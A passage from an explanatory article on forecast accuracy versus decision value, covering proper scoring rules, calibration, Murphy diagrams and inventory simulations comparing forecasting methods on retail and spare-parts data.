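A company may also tolerate small errors without changing its plans. *Profit-oriented sales forecasting* (Van Calster, Van den Bossche and colleagues, 2020) includes this tolerance in a profit formula for monthly sales forecasts at Coca-Cola. An error of up to 1 percent doesn't reduce profit. A larger error reduces profit by 1.5 percent for each percentage point of error, so a 10 percent error reduces it by 15 percent. The formula also favors forecasts that are slightly too high, which the company regards as an investment in the future.

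In a comparison of 26 models on 35 series, 20 of them from Coca-Cola, the top four models were the same by MAPE and by profit, led by a seasonal ARIMA model, a standard statistical method. The order changed further down, where the seasonal naive forecast fell from 7th by MAPE to 12th by profit, and a neural network that used outside data such as the weather rose from 20th to about 14th.

This is weaker evidence about profit than it may appear. The formula doesn't model any actual order or production plan. It calculates profit mostly from the percentage error, so the two rankings were bound to be similar. The study also can't show the effect of different margins, because Van Calster and colleagues ranked the models separately on each monthly forecast, where the margin is the same for every model, and then averaged the ranks.

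### Why accuracy measures often agree anyway

In large comparisons, changing the accuracy measure changes the winner less often than the lognormal table might suggest. In *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* (2021), Koutsandreas and colleagues compared the average ranks of forecasting methods in a large empirical study. They found only small discrepancies between the measures, especially within the same family, such as percentage errors or scaled errors. Van Calster and colleagues also report nearly identical ranks for MAPE, RMSE and MASE, but this was inevitable because, on a single forecast, each of these measures is the same absolute error divided by a constant.

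The M5 data mostly support Koutsandreas and colleagues. The entries' rankings by MASE, which uses absolute errors, and by RMSSE, which uses squared errors, had a correlation of 0.94. When Islam and Mohammed replaced RMSSE with MASE in their own test on these data, every method kept its rank. At Field Nation, however, two methods had a lower average RMSSE than the company's own method but significantly larger absolute errors when all the forecasts were pooled.

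These results are compatible with the table because it isolates something that most comparisons hardly vary. Its four forecasts use the same knowledge of demand and differ only in which number they report. The methods in a typical comparison differ in how much they know, while most of them report roughly the same kind of number, usually something close to the mean or median. The method with advance knowledge of busy days shows what happens then. Here it is next to a method that forecasts the overall median of 100 every day:

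| | MAPE | MAE | RMSE | Profit from ordering the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall median every day | 43.4% | 43.4 | 61.8 | 650 |
| Median for each day | 39.2% | 40.0 | 57.1 | 673 |

Both methods report a median, and the better-informed one has the better result in every column. If methods differ mainly in how well informed they are, the measures will mostly agree, and choosing by accuracy will often be profitable too.

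This agreement depends on the methods being compared. Hewamalage and colleagues multiplied each M5 entry's forecasts by whichever constant between 0 and 2 gave the lowest error. For symmetric MAPE on individual products in individual stores, the best constant was zero for every method, so a forecast of zero sales would have beaten them all on that measure. Symmetric MAPE and MASE still ranked the actual entries in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.89, presumably because the entrants were competing on a squared-error measure and had no reason to submit zeros.

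The measures also agree more when demand is steady. With a log standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the best forecast is 99.0 by MAPE, 100 by MAE and 100.5 by RMSE, so it hardly matters which of the three a shop uses. But the most profitable order is 108.8, because the critical ratio is still 0.8. It earns 775 a day, compared with 762 for ordering 100. The gain is much smaller than with volatile demand, but a shop that compared the four forecasts on accuracy would miss it, because 108.8 ranks last on all three measures.

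## When is a more accurate forecast sure to be worth more?

When two methods both reported a median, the better-informed one was more accurate on every measure and also earned more. Under certain conditions, theory guarantees this result whatever the user's costs. This is easiest to see with a yes-or-no event such as rain, where the forecast is a probability and the user has two options.

### The cost-loss problem

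Suppose a builder can pay $r$ to cover fresh concrete, and rain on uncovered concrete costs 1. Meteorologists call this the cost-loss problem. In other cases, $r$ is the cost of protection divided by the loss, so the fruit grower who paid 100 to avoid a frost loss of 1,000 has an $r$ of 0.1. If the chance of rain is $p$, leaving the concrete uncovered costs $p$ on average, while covering it costs $r$ whether or not it rains. The builder should therefore cover it when $p$ is greater than $r$.

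The usual accuracy measure for such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability $p_t$ and the outcome $y_t$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(p_t-y_t)^2$$

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. If the true probability is $p$ and the forecaster says $x$, the expected score is $p(1-p)+(x-p)^2$, which is lowest when $x=p$. A score is called a proper scoring rule if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the true probability.

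Suppose the chance of rain is 0.6 on half of all days and 0.1 on the rest. An overconfident forecaster can tell the two kinds of day apart but says 0.9 on the wetter days and 0.1 on the others. A rival can't tell them apart and always says 0.35, the overall frequency of rain.

| Forecaster | Says | Brier score | Builder's average cost, $r$ = 0.3 | Builder's average cost, $r$ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
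| Overconfident | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Constant | 0.35 | 0.2275 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Corrected | 0.6 or 0.1 | 0.165 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

The overconfident forecaster has a better Brier score than the constant one and saves money for the builder whose cover costs 0.3. But the builder whose cover costs 0.7 buys it whenever the forecast is 0.9, although the chance of rain on those days is only 0.6. That builder would do better to ignore the forecast, as would any builder with $r$ between 0.6 and 0.9.

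The last row shows the overconfident forecaster with each forecast of 0.9 changed to 0.6. The forecasts are now calibrated, meaning it rains on 60 percent of the days with a forecast of 0.6 and on 10 percent of the days with a forecast of 0.1. The corrected forecaster does at least as well as both of the others at every $r$. The correction required only a record of how often it rained after a forecast of 0.9.

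A common check for calibration is to fit a straight line that predicts the outcome from the forecast. For a calibrated forecast, the line has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 (Krüger and Ziegel, 2018, *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance*). For the overconfident forecaster, the slope is 0.625, because the chance of rain rises by only 0.5 when the forecast rises by 0.8.

Miscalibration can also mislead a user who makes the right decision. A builder whose cover costs 0.95 never buys it with any of these forecasts and loses 0.35 a day on average. But a builder who believed the overconfident forecaster would have budgeted for a loss of 0.50. Raeth and Ludwig therefore also compare the costs users anticipated with those they incurred, a comparison that the standard cost-loss calculation leaves out.

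### More information, correctly used

The corrected forecaster knows everything the constant forecaster knows and can also tell the two kinds of day apart. A builder who has the correct probability $p$ pays $r$ or $p$, whichever is smaller. Splitting the days with a 0.35 chance of rain into days with 0.6 and days with 0.1 can only reduce the average cost:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\min(r,\,0.6)+\tfrac{1}{2}\min(r,\,0.1)\;\le\;\min(r,\,0.35)$$

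At $r$ = 0.3, the left side is 0.20 and the right side is 0.30. At $r$ = 0.7, both are 0.35, because the extra information never changes what the builder does.

The same reasoning works for decisions with any number of options. Someone with the better-informed forecast can always take the action they would have chosen with the other forecast, and has a reason to choose differently only if the extra information makes another action look better. If the probabilities are correct, that action is better on average. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved more generally that one source of information is at least as useful as another for every decision maker exactly when adding random noise to the first can reproduce the second.

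Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, proved the corresponding result for accuracy. They compared two forecasters who each make correct use of what they know, one of whom knows everything the other does and more. The better-informed forecaster's expected score is at least as good under every matching score, meaning one that rewards the number the forecaster was asked for. This holds for means, quantiles and whole distributions. If the score has a unique best forecast, their expected scores are equal only when the extra information never changes the forecast.

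For example, in the earlier shop with lognormal demand, the better-informed method earned more than the best constant order when the shop ordered each day's 0.8 quantile, but less when it ordered each day's median. The theorem doesn't cover the second case, because ordering the median doesn't maximize this shop's expected profit.

Calibration alone is not enough for the guarantee, because the forecaster also has to use the information they have. A forecaster who could tell the two kinds of day apart but still said 0.35 every day would be calibrated, but no more useful than one who couldn't tell them apart. One common case in which one forecast can draw on all the information behind another is when a forecaster updates an earlier forecast. Tonight's forecast for tomorrow can use everything that last week's forecast for the same day used, plus a week of new data.

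Krüger and Ziegel showed that shared information isn't necessary either. Suppose an outcome is the sum of four independent shocks of the same typical size. One forecaster observes two of the shocks and another observes a third, so the forecasters share no information. The first forecaster's expected score is still at least as good as the second's under every score that rewards forecasting the mean.

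The value of calibrated forecasts of the mean, including probabilities, depends on how widely they vary. Krüger and Ziegel proved that one such forecast is at least as good as another under every matching score exactly when its distribution is a spread-out version of the other's. Spreading out means replacing each value with several values that average to it, such as replacing 0.35 with 0.6 and 0.1. Without calibration, more variation can make a forecast worse, as when random noise is added to a good forecast.

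### Equal accuracy, unequal value

Often neither forecaster's information includes the other's. Suppose another town, where it rains on 30 percent of days, has two calibrated forecasts. One is based on a radar that occasionally detects an approaching storm, so it gives a probability of rain of 0.7 on one day in five and 0.2 on the others. The other is based on a barometer and gives 0.5 on half of all days and 0.1 on the rest.

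| Forecast | Brier score | Cost at $r$ = 0.15 | Cost at $r$ = 0.3 | Cost at $r$ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Radar: 0.7 or 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Barometer: 0.5 or 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.125 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Better barometer: 0.55 or 0.05 | 0.1475 | 0.10 | 0.175 | 0.30 |

The radar and the barometer have the same Brier score, but each is worthless to some builder the other helps. A builder whose cover costs 0.15 buys it every day with the radar, because even the low forecast of 0.2 is above 0.15. A builder whose cover costs 0.6 never buys it with the barometer. A better barometer, shown in the last row, is clearly more accurate than the radar but still doesn't help the second builder.

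Allan Murphy and Martin Ehrendorfer showed in 1987 that, in the cost-loss problem, a forecast's accuracy generally determines only a range for its value. A forecast can therefore become more accurate but less valuable. Among calibrated forecasts for this town with a Brier score of 0.17, the average cost to the builder with an $r$ of 0.6 can range from about 0.27 to 0.30.

According to *Proper Calibeating* (2026), reducing miscalibration as measured by the Brier score also limits miscalibration under every other bounded proper scoring rule. There is no such guarantee for the rest of the score, which reflects how well the forecasts separate rainy days from dry ones. Correcting probabilities is therefore a fairly safe improvement for all users, provided that the correction still holds in future. Choosing between two calibrated forecasts may require knowing who will use them.

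### Imperfect models and separate information

According to *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (Patton, 2019), the guarantee requires that one forecaster's information include the other's, that both models have the right form, and that neither has estimation error. When all three conditions hold, mean squared error ranks the forecasts the same way as any other score that rewards forecasting the mean, but if any one fails, the ranking may depend on the score.

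Infinitely many scores make the mean the best forecast, but only squared error treats errors in both directions alike. The others can penalize a forecast that is too low more heavily than one that is too high, or the reverse. The newsvendor's costs instead make a quantile the best forecast.

Patton simulated a series in which each value depends on the previous five. With correct parameters, a model that uses five past values beat one that uses two, which beat one that uses one, under every score tested. When the parameters had to be estimated from the last 36 observations, the five-value model still had lower squared error than the two-value model, but it did worse under sufficiently asymmetric scores. Under those scores, the errors in estimating three extra parameters outweighed the benefit of having the right form.

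In another simulation, one forecaster observes a modest signal that changes frequently, and another observes only whether there is a crisis, which happens in 5 percent of periods and lowers the outcome by 5. Both use their information perfectly. Like the radar and the barometer, they are useful in different situations. The crisis forecaster scores better when low values get more weight, and the other scores better when high values do.

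The same thing can happen with real forecasts. Patton compared one-year forecasts of US inflation from 1982 to 2016. By squared error, the Federal Reserve staff did best, followed by a survey of professional forecasters and then a survey of households. The order changed under some scores that penalize errors in one direction more than the other. The evidence is weak, though, because none of the differences was statistically significant. Some rankings, such as one between two individual professional forecasters, stayed the same under every score Patton tried.

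Patton concludes that whoever asks for forecasts should announce the exact score in advance, not just the quantity to forecast, such as the mean. This is good advice when there is one user with known costs, but a national weather service has users with many different costs and can't choose one score that suits them all.

### Murphy diagrams

For forecasts with many users, *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) proposed a chart that compares the forecasts at every value of $r$. The chart relies on breaking a score down into elementary scores, each of which measures the regret of one type of user. A builder who pays for cover on a dry day has a regret of $r$. A builder who leaves the concrete uncovered on a rainy day loses 1, but covering it would have cost $r$, so the regret is $1-r$.

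Every proper scoring rule for yes-or-no events is a weighted average of these regrets over the possible values of $r$, apart from technical exceptions. The Brier score gives them equal weight and then doubles the result. For the first three forecasters, the average regrets are as follows:

| Forecaster | $r$ = 0.05 | $r$ = 0.3 | $r$ = 0.5 | $r$ = 0.7 | $r$ = 0.95 | Average over all $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
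| Overconfident | 0.033 | 0.095 | 0.125 | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.105 |
| Constant | 0.033 | 0.195 | 0.175 | 0.105 | 0.018 | 0.114 |
| Corrected | 0.033 | 0.095 | 0.125 | 0.105 | 0.018 | 0.083 |

Doubling the values in the last column gives the Brier scores of 0.21, 0.2275 and 0.165. The overconfident forecaster's better Brier score therefore means lower regret on average if users' values of $r$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If most users have an $r$ near 0.7, the constant forecaster serves them better.

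The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It gives more weight to users with an $r$ near 0 or 1. The overconfident forecaster does the most damage to users with an $r$ just below 0.9, and its score of 0.655 is slightly worse than the constant forecaster's 0.647. The corrected forecaster scores 0.499 and is best under both rules.

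A Murphy diagram plots average regret against $r$, with one curve per forecast. If one curve is never above another, its forecast dominates the other, meaning that it is at least as good for every user in the cost-loss problem and under every proper scoring rule. If the curves cross, as those of the overconfident and constant forecasters do at 0.6, some users should prefer one forecast and some the other.

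The curves for the radar and the barometer cross once, at about $r = 0.37$. For calibrated forecasts whose curves cross once, *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) shows that one dominates the other under a narrower class of scores. Because the radar and the barometer have equal Brier scores, the radar does better under any score that gives steadily more weight to users with higher values of $r$.

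In *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) drew the diagram for four sets of solar-flare forecasts. The forecasts from the US weather agency NOAA dominated those from the Korean Space Weather Agency, so anyone choosing between the two on these data could pick NOAA's without knowing their own $r$. The Korean forecasts had a better Brier score than those from Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193, but an infinite logarithmic score, because at least once they gave zero probability to something that then happened. The economist Reinhard Selten objected to the logarithmic score for treating this as "an unforgivable sin". Whether the penalty should be so large depends on whether any user would stake everything on a forecast of zero.

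Dominance may be uncommon. Ehm and colleagues compared how ten artificial forecasters, designed to resemble members of the public, predicted 21 world events. One forecaster dominated the other in only three of the 45 pairs. With so few events, some curves would probably cross by chance even if one forecaster were better for everyone.

Chance can also produce curves that don't cross. Ehm and colleagues found that, over 186 quarters, professional forecasters' probabilities of a US recession had lower average regret at every $r$ than those from a model based on interest rates. But the difference was statistically clear only at low values of $r$, so the evidence of an advantage was firm only for users with cheap protection. Barendse and Patton (2021), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy in the Presence of a Loss Function Shape Parameter*, developed tests that compare two forecasts over a family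 of scores at once, including those in a Murphy diagram.

The diagram also works for point forecasts. For a quantile, the elementary user makes a bet that pays off if the outcome is above some threshold. Each unit a shop orders is such a bet, since the 101st unit sells only if demand is above 100. Adding up the regrets on all the units gives the profit lost compared with perfect foresight. If one forecast of the 0.8 quantile dominates another, it earns at least as much for every shop that has a critical ratio of 0.8 and orders the forecast quantity. Shops with other critical ratios need a separate comparison.

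With three or more possible outcomes, the probabilities can't be reduced to a single number, and Ehm and colleagues report that a similar breakdown into a simple family of users doesn't appear feasible. *On the Nature of the Nonexistence of Ordinal Relationships* examines an orchard with three weather states and three protective actions, where a more accurate forecast need not be more valuable. The guarantee for better-informed forecasters still holds there, but checking every user is harder when one forecaster's information doesn't include the other's.

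### Estimating a real user's $r$

Studies of weather forecasts often report value over a range of $r$ without saying which part of that range is realistic. Dorrington, Finney and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond skill scores*, estimated $r$ for a buyer of French electricity, using actual prices from 2010 to 2018. At the end of each month, the buyer can fix a price for any day of the next month or wait and pay the price set the day before delivery. Waiting is usually cheaper, but costs more when cold weather raises demand. Dorrington and colleagues compared the usual premium for buying early with the extra cost of waiting on high-demand days, and found an $r$ between 0.6 and 0.7.

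With an $r$ of 0.65, the cost-loss calculation showed no value in temperature forecasts made more than about two weeks ahead. RMSE showed no skill by then either, and a score for the whole predictive distribution showed none after 20 days. Yet when Dorrington and colleagues simulated the purchases with actual prices, one system's winter forecasts made more than 15 days ahead still saved money if the buyer bought early only when the forecast put demand in the top third. They attribute the difference to the cost-loss problem's single loss of 1, which counts a mildly cold day the same as an extremely cold one, even though prices rise much more on the extremely cold day.

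A forecast also has to arrive before the decision. A seasonal forecasting system with similar accuracy saved the buyer nothing because it issued its forecasts on the first of each month, just after the deadline for fixing that month's prices. The buyer could therefore use them only for days at least four weeks away.

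## Do more accurate demand forecasts lower inventory costs?

The newsvendor problem covers a single selling period, but most shops and warehouses reorder regularly, keep unsold stock for later and wait days or months for deliveries. One bad forecast can therefore affect several periods, or a later order can correct it before it does any harm. Because costs then depend on more than the forecast errors, researchers simulate stock levels. For products that sell steadily, better forecasts reduce costs in most simulations, though often only slightly. For spare parts that customers seldom order, the most accurate methods can give some of the worst service.

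### From forecast to order

Most of these simulations use an order-up-to policy. At each review, say every Monday, the shop sets a target and orders the difference between the target and the stock it already has, including deliveries on the way. The target has to last until the following order can arrive, so it covers the lead time (the wait between ordering and delivery) plus the time to the next review:

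$$S = \hat{D} + z\,\sigma$$

$\hat{D}$ is the forecast of total demand over that stretch, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its errors, and $z\sigma$ is the safety stock. If the shop wants to avoid shortages 95 percent of the time and the errors are normally distributed, $z$ is 1.64.

Suppose a shop forecasts 100 units a week, reviews its stock weekly and waits two weeks for deliveries. The target has to cover three weeks, so $\hat{D}$ is 300. If $\sigma$ is 50, the safety stock is 82 and the target is 382. With 150 units on the shelf and 100 on the way, the shop orders 132.

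The simulation then subtracts the actual demand from stock, adds any delivery and repeats the steps with the next forecast. Researchers add up the costs of holding stock, placing orders and running short. When they don't know what a shortage costs, they report the service level (the share of periods that end without a shortage) or the fill rate (the share of demand met from stock).

A better forecast saves money mainly by reducing $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ falls from 50 to 40, the safety stock falls from 82 units to 66. The shop also holds an average of about 50 units from its weekly deliveries, so its average stock falls from 132 units to 116. Reducing the errors by 20 percent therefore reduces average stock by 12 percent, with no loss of service.

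The effect can be much larger. *Inventory – forecasting* (Goltsos, Syntetos and colleagues, 2022) reviews work in which a 1 percent improvement in accuracy came with inventory costs 10 to 15 percent lower at comparable service levels. A smaller spread of forecast errors can't alone explain a saving that large, so something else about the forecasts, such as their bias, probably changed too.

### Forecasts that change too often

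*The inventory performance of forecasting methods* (Petropoulos, Wang and Disney, 2019) compares nine forecasting methods and two combinations of methods in an inventory simulation on 334 monthly industry series from the M3-competition. The simulation used lead times of up to 12 months and target service levels of 90, 95 and 99 percent.

MAPA, which combines forecasts from monthly data with forecasts from the same data added up over longer periods, had the lowest symmetric MAPE. The average of two automatic methods, ETS (exponential smoothing) and AutoARIMA, had the lowest MASE. To measure inventory performance, Petropoulos and colleagues combined holding cost, service level and order variance into one score. Lower scores are better, and a method that is average on all three measures gets a score of about 1.

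| Method | MASE | Inventory score | Variance of changes in the 12-month forecast, relative to demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETS and AutoARIMA averaged | 0.827 | 0.962 | 24.9 |
| MAPA | 0.832 | 0.930 | 11.3 |
| ETS | 0.851 | 0.991 | 29.2 |
| Theta | 0.862 | 0.952 | 29.3 |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 0.865 | 0.976 | 22.7 |
| Naive | 0.945 | 1.819 | 87.7 |
| Holt (adds a trend) | 0.961 | 1.134 | 58.7 |

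Across all 11 entries, the rankings by MASE and by inventory score have a correlation of 0.78. The same three methods (naive, Holt and Holt-Winters, which adds seasonality to Holt) ranked in the bottom three on both. A company that chose by MASE would have avoided those three, but might have picked ETS, which came third on accuracy and seventh on inventory.

The naive forecast was slightly more accurate than Holt's method but had a far worse inventory score, because it makes orders swing. If the safety stock stays constant, each order $o_t$ equals the latest demand $d_t$ plus the change in the forecast for the lead time:

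$$o_t = d_t + (\hat{D}_t - \hat{D}_{t-1})$$

Suppose demand rises by 10 units in one month. With a lead time of 12 months, the naive forecast of demand over that period rises by 120, so the company orders an extra 120 units on top of replacing what it sold. If demand then falls back, the company cuts its next order by 120. Suppliers have to cope with these swings, which tend to grow as each company in the chain reacts to its customers' orders (the bullwhip effect). MASE doesn't capture this effect because it compares each forecast with the actual value, not with the previous forecast.

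Order variance matters less to a company whose supplier accepts fluctuating orders at no extra charge. On holding cost and service level alone, MAPA was among the best methods at short lead times but only average at 12 months. Petropoulos and colleagues varied the weights in their score and found that the ranking hardly changed, but they always gave order variance at least a fifth of the weight.

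In *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* (2026), Pritularga and Kourentzes measure stability by how much successive forecasts of the same month or week differ. In their experiments with simulated demand and data from a consumer goods manufacturer, stability was only weakly correlated with accuracy, and stable methods with acceptable accuracy often led to better inventory decisions than the most accurate methods.

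### Differences that disappear in the stockroom

*Forecast accuracy and inventory performance* (Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2025) used Walmart data from the M5 competition to simulate holding, ordering and lost-sales costs under several versions of the order-up-to policy. Accuracy mattered more when the cost of holding a unit was about the same as the cost of losing a sale, or higher. When lost sales cost more, the most accurate method was not always the best for the business, especially with short lead times, frequent stock reviews and intermittent demand.

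Safety stock helps explain this. In the earlier example, suppose a second method forecasts 310 units over the three weeks instead of 300, so the target is 392 instead of 382. If customers then ask for 340, neither method causes a shortage, and the second just leaves 10 more units on the shelf. A retailer that loses a lot on each missed sale keeps a large safety stock, so ordinary errors seldom cause shortages. Its costs depend more on how well it predicts the few very busy weeks. *Product sales probabilistic forecasting* (Spiliotis, Makridakis and colleagues) therefore uses the M5 data to test methods that estimate the upper part of the sales distribution.

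Different forecasts can also lead to the same order because of pack sizes, as with the pallets earlier. *Forecasting Fallacy Exposed* (Robette, 2024) simulated weekly replenishment with a three-day lead time for more than 30,000 M5 series, using about 130 sets of forecasts from the competition. Compared with the other forecast, the one with the lower MAPE gave the same business result in 80 percent of cases, a better one in 12.6 percent and a worse one in 7.3 percent. The results were similar for MAE and squared error.

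The more accurate forecasts produced a net gain of \$5,125, from \$8,376 in gains and \$3,251 in losses. The losses cancelled 39 percent of the gains, which is a good reason to check how a forecast affects costs. Robette concludes that improving the forecast has a negative return in four cases out of five. That would follow if a company paid for each forecast separately, but companies usually buy or build one method for all their products. Robette also has a commercial interest in the argument, because *The last will be first, and the first last* promotes metrics developed by Vekia, the company Robette worked for, that judge forecasts by their business impact instead of their accuracy.

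*Better Forecasts or More Appropriate Stock Control Policies?* (Theodorou and Spiliotis, 2023), another simulation on M5 data, also found that more accurate forecasts generally lowered inventory costs. Improving the stock policy could save more.

### The direction of the bias

As in the newsvendor problem, two methods with the same average error can lead to different costs if one tends to forecast higher. For example, in *Beyond Accuracy*, Marik, Saha and Chatterjee (2026) used seven methods to forecast daily sales of one group of food products in Walmart's California stores, and set each day's order equal to the forecast. Each leftover unit cost 1, and each unit of unmet demand cost 5.

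Accuracy and cost mostly agreed. The naive forecast had the highest RMSE and MAE and cost 4.52 a day per product, while the two neural networks cost about 3.7. But one of those networks, a temporal CNN, had the same MAE as a decision-tree method called gradient boosting, and cost less. Because the MAE is the sum of the average shortage and the average surplus, the published costs reveal how each method's errors were divided:

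| Method | MAE | Average shortage | Average surplus | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (neural network) | 1.243 | 0.615 | 0.628 | 3.70 |
| Temporal CNN (neural network) | 1.293 | 0.595 | 0.698 | 3.67 |
| Gradient boosting | 1.293 | 0.640 | 0.653 | 3.85 |

The temporal CNN forecast slightly too high on average, an inexpensive error when a shortage costs five times as much as a surplus. The LSTM was more accurate and would have led to lower costs if a shortage cost less than 3.5 times as much as a surplus. But the ordering policy was poor. Even orders based on the temporal CNN met only 63 percent of demand, and with these costs a shop should order well above a typical forecast. If it did, the CNN's small upward bias might no longer be an advantage.

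The effect is far larger for spare parts. Chin, Cheng and Gunawan (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Service*, tested 38 methods for a logistics company that supplies equipment parts. A typical part in their data has no demand in 70 percent of months. Customers often order several parts together, and an order counts as filled only if every part is in stock. Chin and colleagues replayed 20,330 real orders with a lead time of six months and the same safety factor $z$ for every method.

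| Method | MASE | Orders filled completely | Stock relative to naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted moving average | 0.80 | 56% | 0.96 |
| Chronos-Bolt (small) | 0.90 | 57% | 0.54 |
| TimesFM | 1.04 | 54% | 0.37 |
| Naive | 1.15 | 63% | 1.00 |
| Croston | 3.38 | 86% | 1.42 |
| ADIDA | 3.55 | 91% | 1.49 |

Across all 38 methods, the correlation between the accuracy and service rankings was −0.555, so the more accurate methods tended to fill fewer orders. The study's version of MASE divides the error in total demand over six months by that of a simple benchmark, so its values aren't comparable with the usual ones. TimesFM forecast about 8 units too few per part over a year. Croston's method, which forecasts order sizes and the time between orders separately, forecast about 9 too many. Most of its error came from months with no orders, and the surplus stock was then available when orders came.

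This is strong evidence about service but weaker evidence about cost, because the methods that filled more orders also held more stock. When Chin and colleagues gave each method the safety factor that minimized its own costs, the correlation weakened to −0.28 and was no longer statistically significant. A company that adjusts its stock policy to its forecasts has less reason to expect a reversal, though accuracy still didn't predict better service. Even at the highest safety factor tested, TimesFM and the weighted moving average filled only 57 to 63 percent of orders, while the methods that forecast too high filled 97 to 98 percent.

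Changing the bias of a single method had the same effect. Multiplying TimesFM's forecasts by 0.75 made them more accurate but lowered the share of periods with demand in which all demand was met, from 64 percent to 59 percent. Multiplying them by 1.39, which roughly removed the bias, raised that share to 68 percent but required 76 percent more stock. In a sample of M5 products with few zeros in the test period, accuracy and service were positively correlated across the 38 methods (0.36).

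Fukuhara, Alabdallah and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Forecast Accuracy and Inventory KPIs*, calculated total costs for spare parts, using 48 scenarios of artificial demand from truck dealers. Croston's method had the lowest cost of the seven methods, at 740,000, with an MAE of 0.52. XGBoost had a lower MAE, 0.43, but cost 820,000. Random forest, another machine-learning method, had the same MAE as XGBoost and almost the same RMSE, but cost only 750,000. Within scenarios, the correlation between MAE and cost averaged −0.16, so methods with a lower MAE didn't tend to have lower costs. The paper doesn't report each method's bias, which leaves the cost gap between the two machine-learning methods unexplained.

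Goltsos and colleagues say that an upward bias in forecasts sometimes helps, but only because it makes up for a safety stock that is too small. A company can correct the safety stock instead of inflating its forecasts, and its budget may need unbiased forecasts anyway.

### Spread and lead time

Safety stocks are often too small because companies underestimate the spread of forecast errors over the lead time. Independent weekly errors with a standard deviation of $\sigma_1$ partly cancel, so their total over $L$ weeks has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{L}\,\sigma_1$. But a company makes all $L$ forecasts at the same time with the same information, so the errors can all be in the same direction. If demand has just risen from 100 to 110 a week and the forecasts are still 100, each forecast is 10 too low, and after four weeks the company is 40 units short.

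Kourentzes and colleagues give the correct variance for simple exponential smoothing, which moves its forecast by a fraction $\alpha$ of the latest error:

$$\sigma_L^2 = \sigma_1^2\,L\left[1+\alpha(L-1)+\tfrac{1}{6}\alpha^2(L-1)(2L-1)\right]$$

With a lead time of $L$ = 4 weeks and a smoothing constant of $\alpha$ = 0.3, the standard deviation of the forecast error over the lead time is 2.98 times the weekly standard deviation, while the square-root rule gives 2. The rule therefore makes the safety stock a third too small. A company that aims to avoid shortages 95 percent of the time would avoid them only about 87 percent of the time, even if the forecasts are unbiased and demand behaves exactly as the method assumes.

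This affects the comparison of spare-parts methods, because Chin and colleagues used the square-root rule over seven months. Methods that forecast too high may have gained by offsetting the rule's error. That can't be the whole explanation, because in a second test they set the target from each method's own distribution of lead-time demand, and the correlation between accuracy and per-part service fell from −0.59 to −0.70.

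The shape of the forecast-error distribution also matters. In the M3 simulation, service levels fell short of their targets at every lead time, most of all at three months. Petropoulos and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the safety-stock formula, which assumes normally distributed errors, although the actual errors were skewed. Estimating the spread from a short history adds to the problem. Kourentzes and colleagues cite work by Prak and others showing that companies with little data underestimate their uncertainty, which can lead to high inventory costs.

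*Experimental Designs for Multi-Item Multi-Period Inventory Control* (2025) separately simulated reducing the bias and reducing the spread of forecast errors for products that share limited capacity. Reducing the spread raised expected profit even though the forecasts were already centered on the true mean.

Weekly errors can also be a poor guide when stock takes several weeks to arrive, because errors in different weeks can cancel out. If one method's errors over four weeks are 10, −10, 10 and −10 units, its MAE is 10 but its total error is zero. Another method that forecasts 6 units too low every week has an MAE of only 6, but its four-week forecast is 24 units too low. A company with a four-week lead time should therefore compare methods by their error in total demand over four weeks.

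### From stores to warehouses

Retail chains usually supply their stores from a warehouse, so a forecast can affect stock in both places. Marik and colleagues also simulated this arrangement with the Walmart data. They report that errors at the warehouse spread to several stores at once, but give no cost figures for it.

*Deepbullwhip* (2026) reports costs for a supply chain with several stages, simulated over 1,000 paths of artificial demand. Replacing the naive forecast with a moving average raised total cost from 1,743 to 1,960, and exponential smoothing raised it to 1,908, although both slightly improved the fill rate at the fourth stage. DeepAR, a neural network, had the lowest cost, 1,718, but its fill rate at the first stage was 50 percent, compared with 70 to 80 percent for the simpler methods. It cost 1.4 percent less than the naive forecast, so a somewhat higher cost of shortages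 could reverse their ranking.

Better accuracy produced savings more predictably in another two-stage supply chain. In *Forecast errors and inventory performance under forecast information sharing*, Ali, Boylan and Syntetos (2012) studied the effects of companies in a supply chain sharing their forecasts. The inventory savings depended on how much accuracy improved, whatever the pattern of demand. They checked this result on sales data from a large European superstore.

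### What the simulations assume

Most retail simulations treat recorded sales as demand. This makes large orders look less profitable than they would have been, which favors methods that forecast too low. Goltsos and colleagues note that online sellers and wholesalers can often record unmet demand, while shops usually can't.

Stockouts can be common. In the VN2 competition, entrants placed weekly orders for 599 combinations of store and product, and the products were out of stock in 10.6 percent of the weekly records. *One Global Model, Many Behaviors* (Szabłowski, 2026) describes the winning entry, which treated those weeks as missing data instead of zero demand. Its orders led to inventory costs of 3,763 euros, 13.2 percent less than a benchmark that combined a moving average with a fixed four weeks of stock. The entry differed from the benchmark in both its forecasting method and its ordering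 rule, so the result doesn't show how much of the saving came from better forecasts.

The cost figures are usually assumptions as well. The VN2 organizers set the cost of a lost sale at 1.0 and the cost of holding a unit for a week at 0.2. Robette took margins, pack sizes and service targets from outside sources because the M5 data didn't include Walmart's figures. Fukuhara and colleagues gave every truck part the same price and lead time. Since the best method can change with the cost of a shortage, a company should repeat the comparison with its own figures.

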